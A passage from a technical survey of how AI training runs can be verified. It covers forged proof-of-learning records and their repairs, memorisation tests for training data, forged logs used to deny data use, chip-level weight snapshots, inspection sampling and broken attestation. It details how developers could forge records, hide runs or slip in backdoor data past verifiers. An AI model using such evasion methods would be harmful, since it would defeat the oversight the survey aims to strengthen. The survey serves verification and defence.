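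Lowering the threshold enough to catch these records would also reject honest ones. Searching for straight lines does not help, because a forger can use any path with small enough gaps. A person reading the log would probably question a learning rate near zero, but the protocol does not forbid one, and honest trainers often lower the rate towards the end of a run.

The repair is to scale the threshold to the size of the update. Let g be the change in the weights between two logged checkpoints and g′ the change that the verifier obtains by re-execution. The verifier accepts the segment only if

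‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the update and α is a constant. In the forged record, g is small and g′ is practically zero. The gap between them is about as long as g and far longer than g′, so the segment fails however small the forger makes the steps. The rule also limits the difference in direction. With α = 1, the two updates can point at most 60 degrees apart. Noise from the chips rarely changes the direction of an update much, since training would otherwise fail.

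With α = 1, this rule stopped every attack known in 2022. It is still a rule of thumb, because 60 degrees is a generous allowance and the right limit depends on the hardware and software. Fang and colleagues prove that a tightest threshold exists for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, but nobody knows how to calculate it without an exact description of the noise. Even this threshold may accept too many forged steps, and any tighter one would reject too many honest steps.

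### Steps chosen for inspection

In the original protocol, the verifier re-executes only the Q largest updates of each epoch, and the other attack by Fang and colleagues exploits this. A forger who knows Q makes that many honest updates per epoch with a high learning rate and fills in the rest with small invented ones, so the verifier checks only the honest updates.

Fang and colleagues tested this with Q = 5. The verifier picked the five honest updates every time and accepted the record. With one checkpoint per step, the forger would do 5 of the 390 steps in each epoch honestly, or about 1.3% of the work. Checking a sixth update would have exposed the fraud.

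Random sampling takes this control away from the forger, but it gives only a probability of catching an invalid update, so an accepted record may still contain one. Fang and colleagues wanted a "representative" subset, one that is certain to include an invalid update whenever the log contains any, but they found no method for choosing one smaller than the whole log.

### Why nobody can prove that forging is expensive

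These repairs deal with records that contain invalid steps. A thief might also use less computation than the original trainer to find a valid record, in which every step is genuine training and the last step produces the stolen weights. Re-execution cannot expose such a record. Whether knowing the final weights makes this possible is an open question.

Anyone can honestly produce a valid record for a simple model. The toy model's total loss has a single lowest point, at w = 1.6, so everyone who trains it to the end gets the same weight. A neural network's loss has many low points. Fang and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random start and the order of the batches. Pairs of ResNet-20 models ended up about 71 units apart on average, although each model's weight vector was only about 55 units long. A thief who retrains a network will therefore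 get different weights, and has to use the stolen weights to steer the training toward them.

Fang and colleagues tried two ways of steering a model towards the stolen weights. They first took a model with a new random start and trained it for one step on each training example, one at a time. None of these steps brought it closer to the stolen weights. The same was true after 200 epochs of training the model to imitate the stolen one. Since the update for a batch is the average of the updates for its examples, they conclude that reordering the data is unlikely to work. They then tried synthetic data, alternating between adjusting the data to pull the model towards the stolen weights and training the model on the data. When the loss for one objective fell, the loss for the other often rose.

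One research group's failed attempts are moderately good evidence that the task is hard, but they don't prove it. A proof would have to show that no algorithm, given the data and the final weights, can produce a valid record with less computation than honest training is expected to take. This requires knowing which paths of gradient descent lead to a given minimum and how much computation it takes to find one. Learning theory has no such results for neural networks. Fang and colleagues prove that an algorithm using less computation would have to produce records from a narrow set much more often than honest training does. That might one day help a verifier recognise forged records, but it doesn't rule out such an algorithm.

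One suggested defense is to rely more on commitments. If the trainer has to commit to all the data before submitting the record, a forger must prepare convincing data for every step, including steps that nobody will check. Timestamps stop a thief who later claims the same final weights. Neither measure helps against a developer who forges the record from the start and publishes first.

### Seeds that depend on the data

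*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data, which has to convince a verifier that a model came from one particular dataset. The verifier must accept an honest transcript with high probability, and must reject with high probability any transcript a forger could feasibly produce that names a different dataset. The forger may use more computation than the original training took, a case the 2021 definition left out. The paper's methods are practical tests, and Choi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that they meet the definition.

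They begin with the random seed. The trainer hashes every item of the dataset, joins the hashes together with a freely chosen 32-bit number r, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data items, and ∘ joins strings end to end. Public random-number generators use the seed s to produce the starting weights and the order of the data. The number r lets an honest trainer repeat an experiment with a different seed.

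To invent an example that pushes the weights towards a target, a forger has to know the weights at that training step. Those weights depend on the seed, which depends on every item in the dataset, including the invented one. Changing one bit of one item changes the starting weights and the entire data order, so the invented example no longer fits. The rearranged starting weights of Zhang and colleagues also fail, because the verifier can recompute the starting weights from the data. Trying different values of r doesn't help much, because there are only about four billion, far too few to find a start close to millions of chosen weights by luck.

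The scheme would fail if someone could invent data that push the weights in a chosen direction whatever their current values, but nobody knows how to do this. The trainer also has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch so that the verifier can tell whether the model learned each item in the part of the run that the seed assigned to that item.

### Testing what the model has just learned

A valid seed does not show that the trainer carried out the training. Re-execution can show it for a few segments, and Choi and colleagues wanted a cheaper test to apply to all of them. They found one in a side effect of training. For a while after a model has trained on a piece of text, it predicts that text better than comparable text that it has never seen. To measure this, they compare two losses:

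M(d, W) = E[L(d′, W)] − L(d, W)

The first term is the average loss of the model with weights W on text d′ that the trainer held out of training. The second is the model's loss on the item d. If the average held-out loss is 3.0 and the loss on a logged passage is 2.8, the memorisation score M is 0.2. The seed also determines which items the trainer holds out, so a forger can't choose them.

The change in this score between two successive checkpoints,

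ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

shows most clearly when the model learned the item. In an honest run, it is on average highest at the checkpoint that follows directly after the segment containing the item. If a forger made up checkpoint i, the model at that checkpoint has no special familiarity with the data of segment i, and the peak is missing.

The same scores give an upper limit on how much of a segment's data the trainer skipped. Choi and colleagues take the level of ΔM below which, say, the lowest 10% of the held-out items fall, and count how many of the logged items also fall below it. Skipped items behave like held-out text, so about 10% of them should lie below the level. If the trainer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, then

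κ ≤ λ = (share of logged items below the level) / (share of held-out items below the level)

If 1% of the logged items lie below the level, λ is 0.1, and the trainer skipped at most about a tenth of the data. If λ were 0.6, the trainer could have skipped up to 60% of the data. That wouldn't prove any data was skipped, but the verifier would treat it as a reason to re-execute the segment.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each. That came to about 8.8 billion tokens, slightly less than one full pass through the data, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released the exact order of the training data. Across models from 70 million to a billion weights, the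 effect was clearer in the larger ones. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate falls.

Most of the tests needed only a 1% sample of each segment's items. Testing at this rate and checking the data order together take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, assuming that measuring the loss on an item takes a third as much as training on it. For a $100 million run, that is about $1.3 million, not including the cost of re-executing suspicious segments. To score a re-executed segment, Choi and colleagues divide the reproduction error by the average length of the logged and repeated updates. An honest segment scores near 0, and one with a learning rate near zero scores about 2.

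### How the tests performed

Choi and colleagues forged transcripts of their own GPT-2 runs to find out what these tests catch.

A simulated gluing attack switched from one training run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, which a verifier can detect without doing any training. The join also appeared in the memorisation scores. After the switch, the model showed a trace of memorisation of the most recent data but none of the earlier data, whereas an honestly trained model still shows a little memorisation of that earlier data.

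A forger can hide the jump by inserting invented checkpoints between the two runs. Choi and colleagues trained a model up to the fifth checkpoint and drew a straight line from there to a final model. They chose points on the line so that the loss on held-out text looked just like that of an honest run, which would fool a verifier who checks only the model's performance. But a 1% sample was enough to show that the memorisation peaks were missing at the invented checkpoints. A forger could create each peak by briefly training the invented checkpoint on the matching data, but this moves the weights further, and a verifier may notice the unusually large change.

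To test subtraction, the researchers left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. λ stayed close to its ideal value for honest segments and distinguished them even from segments missing only 5% of their data. Detecting subtraction matters because a developer might leave out data to exaggerate the amount of training or to make room for something else.

Undeclared extra data are the hardest case for the memorisation test, because the verifier doesn't have the text and so can't measure the model's familiarity with it. Choi and colleagues added extra data to one segment, either 50% more web text or 5% computer code from GitHub. The memorisation scores looked normal, but the weights had moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and re-executing the segment with only the declared data led to a clearly different checkpoint. If a trainer spreads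 extra data across a large part of the run, re-executing a few randomly chosen segments will probably expose it. If the trainer puts it into one segment, the verifier can use the larger weight change to find that segment. A trainer could suppress this signal by leaving out as much declared data as it adds, which makes the subtraction test important.

Several kinds of forgery get through:

- A modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which can be enough to train on copyrighted books or plant a backdoor.
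- Small direct edits to the weights, which can also plant a backdoor.
- A learning rate temporarily lower than the logged one, which may shrink a suspicious change in the weights.
- Combinations of attacks that defeat the test for each one separately.

The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from automatic or human scores of its own attempts at tasks. The trainer can't hash the data before the run, because the model produces them during it. Choi and colleagues allow for datasets that arrive in instalments, with a new seed for each, as long as each instalment is large enough to have an unpredictable order. This fits poorly when the model producing the data changes after every batch. The method therefore leaves out a kind of training that California's SB 53 counts towards its threshold.

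According to the published version of the paper, the first group of defences is meant to prevent a second transcript that uses different data but produces the same weights when re-executed. Choi and colleagues report that the tests together defeat every attack published against proof-of-learning at that time. This is a substantial result for a single GPT-2 setup, but outsiders have done little hostile testing of the kind that discredited the 2021 claim within months.

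### Denying that data were used

Forged records can also hide a single training example. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Anvith Thudi and colleagues, introduced forgeability. Two datasets are forgeable if a trainer can log the same checkpoints with either. In the toy run, the first step on (x = 1, y = 2) has slope −2 and takes the weight from 0 to 0.2. The example (x = 2, y = 1) also has slope (0 − 1) · 2 = −2, so it produces the same update. A trainer could replace the first example with the second in the log, and the log would still pass re-execution, falsely indicating that the model was never trained on (1, 2).

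With real data, the trainer looks for a batch that omits the unwanted item but produces an update close to the original. Thudi and colleagues proved that a close match becomes more likely as batches get larger, because each item then has less influence on the average. A developer could use the resulting log to claim that it had deleted someone's personal data from a model when it had only edited the training history.

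Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used the technique against membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to test whether it was trained on a particular item. They produced logs that a developer could use to deny training on at least 98.8% of the items in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The denials held up against five standard membership tests but failed for unusual items, which no combination of other items could imitate. A developer would therefore find it easier to deny having used an ordinary photograph than a very distinctive one.

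A forged log passes only if the verifier tolerates its errors. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared these errors with honest reproduction errors on four small networks of 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least ten thousand times as large as the largest honest one in 32-bit training and in one of two 16-bit formats. In the other 16-bit format, bfloat16, which rounds more coarsely, it was a hundred times as large. A verifier who knows how large honest errors get would easily catch these forgeries.

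Replacing one item in a batch of a hundred produced an error in bfloat16 that was sometimes the same size as the error in an honest record and sometimes ten times that size, depending on how well the model had already learned the item. Once an item's loss is small, it barely affects the update, and almost any other well-learned item can take its place. Early in training, its effect is larger and harder to imitate. If the model trains for many epochs, the forger has to hide those early appearances too. With a language model trained on its data only once, the forger would have a single appearance to hide, which could fall late in the run.

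The verifier must set the threshold correctly, which Suliman and colleagues found difficult across different chips. For LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, the honest error was about 10⁻⁸ when they trained and re-executed on the same type of NVIDIA GPU, and about 10⁻⁷ on two different types. In deterministic mode, it was zero on the same type but about 10⁻⁶ across types. A verifier that calibrates on its own GPU and sets the threshold at 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject an honest developer who used a different type. The exact replay methods in the previous section avoid this problem because the verifier can require an exact match from any supported chip.

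With exact replay, the forger needs a different batch that produces exactly the same update. Suliman and colleagues show that for some networks infinitely many such batches exist if the data can take any value, but most are not valid data because, for instance, they contain pixel values outside the range from 0 to 255. The researchers conjecture that finding a valid one is infeasible even for very simple models.

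*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) addresses approximate forgery. It proves that, under mild conditions, the volume of possible data that imitates a given update to within an error ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in an item and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d = 10 and r = 2, halving the error divides the upper bound on this volume by 16, and for a photograph with thousands of values the reduction is far greater. Random data will therefore almost never imitate the update, so a forger has to construct unusual data, which a statistical test might detect.

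This supports the view that forgery leaves traces, but whether a rare forgery can be detected depends on the data the forger chooses. The verifier needs a good idea of what normal data look like, and web text contains a lot of strange material. If the forger swaps in real items from the same dataset, as Kong and colleagues did, the data will not look strange, but the error is larger. The safest fix is still for the trainer to commit to the data and their order before the run. *zkUnlearner* (2025) instead uses cryptographic proofs that a developer has deleted data, and adds countermeasures against two published ways of choosing substitute batches.

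### Two records for one model

A court in an ownership dispute may have two training records and only need to decide which is genuine. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation under the strong assumption that the thief knows the model, the training data, the settings and even the random seed.

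Their most dangerous attack hides the theft in the training program. The thief starts from honest random weights and real data but adds a loss term that grows with the model's distance from the stolen weights. As the model learns its task, this term pulls it towards the stolen weights, and it reaches them in far fewer epochs than honest training needs. Jia and colleagues had ruled this out because the stolen weights would appear in the thief's description of the method. But if the parties hand over ready-made programs instead of readable code, a verifier can't easily see the extra term. Requiring source code would help, but it would mean more work for the verifier.

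Chang and colleagues also broke an earlier scheme that uses only statistics about the checkpoints, so that the owner doesn't have to show any data. The scheme compares six properties of the two records. They forged a record backwards from the stolen model to the start by training with wrong labels, and assumed that the owner had saved checkpoints only every five epochs. The two records had the same result on five properties. The sixth is the largest change between successive checkpoints, which should be smaller in an honest record, but it was 0.021 in the honest record and 0.019 in the forged one, so the scheme would have picked the thief's record as the honest one.

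In their own scheme, the verifier creates a small set of synthetic images for each record, such that training on them follows the logged path as closely as possible. The verifier then trains three new networks on each set and measures their accuracy on real test data. The record whose images produce the most accurate networks wins. The reasoning is that an honest path carries more information about the real data than one shaped by the stolen weights or by interpolation, so images that reproduce it will resemble real ones more closely.

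The researchers compared one honest record with seven forged ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three networks of different sizes. With the largest synthetic sets they tried, 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, the honest record had the highest accuracy in all six combinations of network and dataset. Its accuracy was only 1.07 times that of the best forgery for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but 1.41 times for the largest network on CIFAR-100. With smaller synthetic sets, the scheme often favored a forged record over the honest one. In the worst case, the smallest network on CIFAR-10 with 100 images, the honest record had only 0.54 times the accuracy of the best forgery.

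A verifier would therefore have to know in advance that its synthetic set is large enough, which it can only learn by testing records whose origin it knows. The scheme also needs at least two records to compare, and most regulatory checks involve only one. If both parties forged their records, its result still favors one of them. The theoretical argument for the scheme assumes that a thief cannot find data producing a chosen update with less computation than a training step takes, which is part of what Fang and colleagues left open.

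*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces re-execution with watermarks, patterns that a trainer hides in the weights and can later extract. It divides training into stages and embeds a new watermark in each. Each watermark comes from a hash of the weights at the end of the previous stage, so a forger can't change one stage without redoing those that follow. The verifier extracts the watermarks and compares them with the hashes, without seeing any training data. In tests on image and text models, verification took 1.5% to 10% as much computation as re-execution, and forging a record took 1.1 to 4 times as much computation as making an honest one.

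That is enough for trade in models on marketplaces, which is what the scheme is for. Deng and colleagues assume that a forger who has to spend as much as an honest trainer will give up, and they don't consider theft within a company or grey markets. But a government that wants a false history for a model wouldn't mind paying an extra 10%. The watermarks also don't show which data the trainer used, so they can't replace proof-of-training-data for checking compliance.

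The table sets out where each attack and its repair stand, leaving aside false reports from the chips themselves.

| Attack | Weakness | Repair | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering data so that one step reaches the stolen weights | The forger can choose the data after seeing the weights | Commitments to the data; seeds derived from the data | Two groups failed to make the attack work |
| Altering data so that the weights barely move | Long intervals and a loose threshold | Shorter intervals and a tighter threshold | The repair worked on CIFAR-100 |
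| Logging a learning rate near zero | A fixed threshold accepts any very small step | Threshold scaled to the size of the update | The repair stopped all attacks known in 2022, without a proof |
| Making a few honest steps the largest | The forger can predict which steps the verifier checks | Random choice after the trainer has fixed the log | Large forgeries rarely survive; small ones often do |
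| Gluing runs together or inventing checkpoints | Re-execution is too expensive for every segment | Memorisation test on every segment | The test caught both on GPT-2 |
| Skipping part of the logged data | Re-execution is too expensive for every segment | Memorisation test, then re-execution | The test flagged even 5% of skipped data on GPT-2 |
| Adding undeclared data | The verifier can't test for data it doesn't have | Re-execution of random and suspicious segments | Small additions still get through |
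| Editing the weights slightly | The edit is smaller than the tolerance | Exact replay of the edited segment | Sampling will probably miss a single edit |
| Replacing batches to deny the use of data | The verifier tolerates rounding errors | Exact replay; commitments to the data and their order | Verifiers can detect most cases; single items in coarse 16-bit training are doubtful |
| Pulling training towards the stolen weights | The verifier can't read the training program | Source code; comparison by means of synthetic images | The comparison works with large synthetic sets and fails with small ones |
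| Finding a cheap but valid path to known weights | No theory rules it out | Commitments and timestamps | Open; no one has published a working attack |

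## Tying the record to particular chips

Every check so far starts from a record that the trainer hands over, so none can reveal a second run that the trainer didn't disclose. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed starting from the chips instead. The chips that companies use for large-scale training would keep small traces of their work, and the owner would have to explain each trace with a training record. Shavit presented this as a plan with unsolved problems, and most of it has not been implemented.

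### What the chip logs

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so the training software splits the weights into pieces called shards and gives one to each chip. Each chip updates its shard after every step, so its memory always holds a current piece of the model.

At random moments, the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, would briefly pause the chip and send a copy of its shard to the attached computer, where the owner stores it. The firmware would also compute a hash of the shard. It could write this hash into a small memory on the chip that no other program can change. Alternatively, the chip could sign the hash with its private key, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and resume work only when the server confirms receipt. The on-chip memory suits data centres with no connection to the outside world.

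These weight snapshots have to be taken at random times, because an owner who knew the time in advance could load a harmless model just before. They should also be rare, because the other chips may have to wait during each one. Shavit's example rate is 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days on average. At that rate, a run on 4,000 chips would pause about 400 times a day. If each pause held up the whole run for one second, the run would lose about 0.5% of its time.

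Different training programs store the weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware needs their location. It could log the locations that the owner declares, along with a copy of the running program, and the verifier could later check that the two agree. A stricter alternative is for a trusted server to check and sign each program before the chip will run it, much as Apple does with iPhone apps.

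Chips cannot yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until they can, Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging and press owners to reduce the exempt share over time. This leaves a serious gap, because a dishonest owner would do the forbidden training on the exempt chips.

The chip also has to run firmware that takes snapshots. It must refuse any version that lacks the chipmaker's signature, and the chipmaker must sign only versions that take snapshots. The chip must refuse older signed versions too, or the owner could reinstall one. NVIDIA has used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

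All of this depends on trusting the chipmaker. A Chinese inspector checking an American laboratory would have to believe that NVIDIA had not left a way to switch off the logging. As a partial remedy, Shavit proposes that chipmakers use published designs for the security circuits, which any government can examine. By 2023, NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Microsoft had agreed to build one such design, called Caliptra, into their chips.

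### How one shard identifies a run

For every snapshot, the owner has to produce a training transcript that leads to a model containing the hashed shard. The verifier can test the transcript with the methods of the previous section and re-execute the segment in which the chip took the snapshot. Because the hash covers only one shard, that shard has to be enough to identify the run.

A snapshot of one shard can identify a training run because it contains millions or billions of numbers. A million weights, even rounded to one bit each, allow 2^1,000,000 combinations, so two different runs will not arrive at the same shard by chance. The shard also depends on the rest of the model. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs v·w·x, and the snapshot covers only w. With w = 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1, a loss of half the squared error and the training example (x = 1, y = 2), one step moves w to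 0.65 if v is 1, but to 0.7 if v is 2. An owner who invents a false history for v therefore gets the wrong value for w.

In the toy run, the made-up example (1, 7.2) was enough to explain the single weight 0.72. To explain a shard, a made-up history has to give the right value for millions of weights at once. Shavit argues that this is probably about as hard as forging a record for the whole model, as long as the shard contains weights from more than one layer. This is an intuition, not a proof, and the previous section left open whether forging a whole model's record is hard. The forger here also has advantages over a thief, because the forger is the model's owner, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to do twice the computation to hide a forbidden run.

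The owner could falsely claim that the snapshot shows random starting weights from before any training, or report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from weights that a known formula produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

The verifier also has some advantages. The chip can log the hash of the trainer's commitment to the data and settings, which proves that the commitment is older than any later snapshot. When making the commitment, the trainer doesn't know what the snapshots will contain or which tests the verifier will use. Verifiers can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for inspecting nuclear facilities. Reinforcement learning remains a problem, as it does for the memorisation test.

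### Accounting for the chips' time

A proof-of-learning shows that a run took place. Snapshots can also provide evidence that a run did not take place, because the owner has to account for everything on the chips. That includes small runs, since without a transcript a verifier can't tell whether a shard comes from a small run or a large one.

If an owner has 100,000 chips and each logs an average of 0.1 snapshots per day, the chips log about 300,000 snapshots over 30 days, or 3 million chip-days. A secret run using 115,000 of those chip-days leaves about 11,500 snapshots. To hide each one, the owner must either produce a false transcript that passes the verifier's tests or remove the snapshot from the chip. If the verifier picks chips at random and finds a genuine, permitted run behind every snapshot on them, a secret run of that size is unlikely to have happened.

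The same method could cover chips that only run a finished model to answer users' questions. Their memory holds that model's weights, and the owner can account for them with the transcript of the training run that produced them.

The conclusion is probabilistic, and it applies only to chips that log snapshots and that the verifier knows about. It also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which people can use for small-scale training. Shavit accepts this limit, partly because checking everyone's personal computer would be intolerable.

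### How many chips to inspect

The verifier can't simply trust the logs that chips send in. Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see. The verifier therefore has inspectors examine a random sample of chips. An inspector first checks that the chip's serial number matches the one the verifier asked for, which also shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. The inspector then checks each hash in the chip's log against the transcripts the owner has reported, and looks for signs of tampering with the logging. The inspection can take place in the data centre, or the owner can remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site.

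The number of inspections depends on how much of the owner's hardware a forbidden run would occupy. Let H be the number of operations in the run, a the number that one chip performs per day, T the length of the run in days and C the number of chips the owner has. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). It must also have taken a snapshot. If chips take f snapshots per day on average, at random times, a chip used throughout an inspection period of Tₘ days has at least one with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). The chance that a single inspection finds evidence is the product of the two:

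x = H/(aTC) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

As in the sampling of training segments, s inspections all miss with probability (1 − x)^s. To catch the run with probability p, the verifier has to inspect

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x) · (Tₘ/T)

chips in each period. The last factor lowers the number for runs that last several periods, because the verifier gets a new chance in each.

Shavit applies this to a projected larger version of Chinchilla with 280 billion weights, which would need 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day, so the run takes about 114,600 chip-days. To finish in 30 days, it needs 3,819 chips. If the owner has 100,000, that is 3.82% of them. With f = 0.1 and monthly inspections, 95.0% of the chips in the run have a snapshot, so x is 3.63%. For a 90% chance of detection,

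s = ln(0.1) / ln(0.9637) ≈ 62 chips a month

or about 758 a year. Shavit's own table has 771. The difference is harmless and apparently comes from replacing ln(1 − x) with −x, a common shortcut for small x.

The formula assumes that any snapshot from the run is incriminating, but this is true only of snapshots taken after the run has passed the legal limit, because until then the owner could still have stopped. The 62 inspections therefore catch a run that performs another 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations after it reaches a limit of that size. To catch runs at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in total, a verifier has to put half that number into the formula, which roughly doubles the inspections.

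Slowing the run down barely helps the owner avoid detection. If the run uses 382 chips for ten months instead of 3,819 for one, each inspection is one-tenth as likely to hit one of them, but the verifier inspects for ten times as long. The chance of detection falls only from 90% to 89.6%. Running faster on more chips makes detection more likely. On all 100,000 chips, the run would take a little over a day and leave a snapshot on 10.8% of them, and 62 inspections would catch it 99.9% of the time.

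### When many owners share a run

An owner can hide a training run more effectively by using other people's chips. Suppose a government orders 100 companies, each with 100,000 chips, to contribute 38 chips apiece to the run. A verifier who inspects 62 chips at one company has a 2% chance of finding the run.

Shavit therefore proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the world's entire stock of chips. For a pool of 10 million chips, the formula gives about 6,300 inspections a month, or 77,000 a year. That is a hundred times as many as for one owner, but the same share of the chips. The table shows monthly inspections for this run and three others that Shavit considers, assuming the same 30 days, snapshot rate and 90% chance of detection.

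| Run | Operations | H100s needed for 30 days | Inspections, pool of 100,000 | Inspections, pool of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 121 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 988 | 244 | 24,500 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 3,819 | 62 | 6,300 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 48,997 | 4 | 490 |

Worldwide inspection is therefore practical only for very large training runs. Enforcing a limit at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take a few thousand inspections a year, while enforcing a ban on runs the size of GPT-3 would take about 2.4 million.

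Faster chips increase the work, because a run of a given size then needs fewer of them. For 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculated that detecting a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this takes about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, about 3% of the world's AI computing power. With 22 million H100s, the run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would require about 170,000 inspections a year, which is still within reach of an agency the size of the IAEA.

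### Who holds the chips

To sample chips at random, the verifier needs a list of them. Shavit proposes that an international group of governments keep a register of all chips for large-scale training, starting at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the required level of detail, so inspectors could count their output, for instance with cameras on the key machines. Several companies then cut, package and sell the finished silicon. Each would have to record what it received and passed on, and the last company to have a missing chip would be responsible for it. The register would link each chip's serial number to its final owner and record later sales. Inspections would also test the register by revealing chips that are not where they should be.

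Today's chip trade is far from this. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. Tavenner quotes an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If these were as fast as H100s, fewer than 1% of them would be enough for the 30-day run in the example. At the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A register that began in 2027 would not include these chips at first, and most of them would lack the logging firmware.

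Even an accurate register would name only the holder of the chips. If the holder is a cloud company, other evidence is needed to link it to the customer who used the chips, and to link that customer to any sponsor.

### Device keys and attestation

Chips that sign their logs must be able to prove their identity, and current data-centre GPUs can do this through a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a device identity into each chip, tied to a secret key. On request, the chip computes hashes of its firmware and settings and signs them. The verifier then checks the signature against certificates that lead back to the manufacturer.

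The server's main processor runs the program that uses the GPU, so the verifier has to check the processor as well. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which encrypts the program's memory so that even the server's operator can't read it. The processor signs a hash of the software it loaded at the start. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with the latest NVIDIA chips. A remote verifier receives signed statements from both the processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only if both statements are valid. Data then stay encrypted as they move between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

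NVIDIA's previous generation, which includes the H100, can also do this. NVIDIA does not publish full specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how the system works from scattered sources. The lack of full specifications is a drawback for a foreign government that has to rely on the system.

A developer could use attestation to add useful evidence to a training record. If the attested software is a training program that also hashes its data and final weights, the signed statement links the program, data and weights to particular hardware. *PAL*M* (2026) uses the H100's attestation to support claims about the properties of large models. But the developer chooses which runs to attest, so attestation can't rule out a secret run, which snapshots are meant to do. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out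 that attestation also doesn't show where the machine is.

### When the owner can open the machine

Attestation can be trusted only if the keys stay secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel servers rated as fully trusted and up to date, using physical access to the machines and equipment that cost less than $1,000. With a stolen key, they could sign false statements that passed as genuine. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, so that GPU programs running without protection appeared to run in a protected environment.

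According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the processors now in use with an update. Intel and AMD don't design these products to defend against attackers with physical access, and *PAL*M* also leaves such attacks out of its threat model. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone, without physical access, can extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of an earlier generation of AMD server processors.

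How much this matters depends on who has the machine. When a company fine-tunes a model on rented chips, the cloud provider has them, and it would risk its reputation for little gain by attacking them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, run the machines that produce the attestations. Under a treaty, the suspect is the developer or its government, which owns the machines and can take its time opening them. An American or Chinese cloud company would hardly count as neutral in that case.

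A forged attestation can also implicate someone else. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who runs a program on his own machine and makes it appear to have run at a trusted organisation. An investigator who relied on attestation could then attribute a training run to the wrong company. The paper proposes that organisations endorse their own machines, so that a valid attestation from an unlisted machine is not enough. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) matches the attestation with a second statement, signed by the cloud provider, that the machine is in its data centre. Both methods move part of the trust from the chip to an organisation that controls the building.

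Shavit's design accounts for the possibility of broken attestation by having inspectors look for damage afterwards. The keys stolen in *TEE.fail* came from the server's main processor, and an inspector who examined only the GPU would probably find nothing wrong, so the inspection would have to cover the whole server. The register could also help by listing the key that belongs to each machine. Chuang and colleagues similarly suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places. Otherwise, an owner who extracts one key can use it to vouch for thousands of machines.

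### What exists at the end of 2026

Customers can buy products with signed firmware, device keys and attestation. The weight snapshots, the worldwide register and the inspections are still only proposals. In 2025, Reuel and colleagues listed verifying a chip's location and making hardware resistant to tampering as open problems.

Inspections need the least new technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) says that inspectors could start counting chips, looking for tampering and setting up cameras almost immediately if governments let them into the data centres. Without snapshots, however, a visit can show that the chips are there but gives little information about what they have computed.

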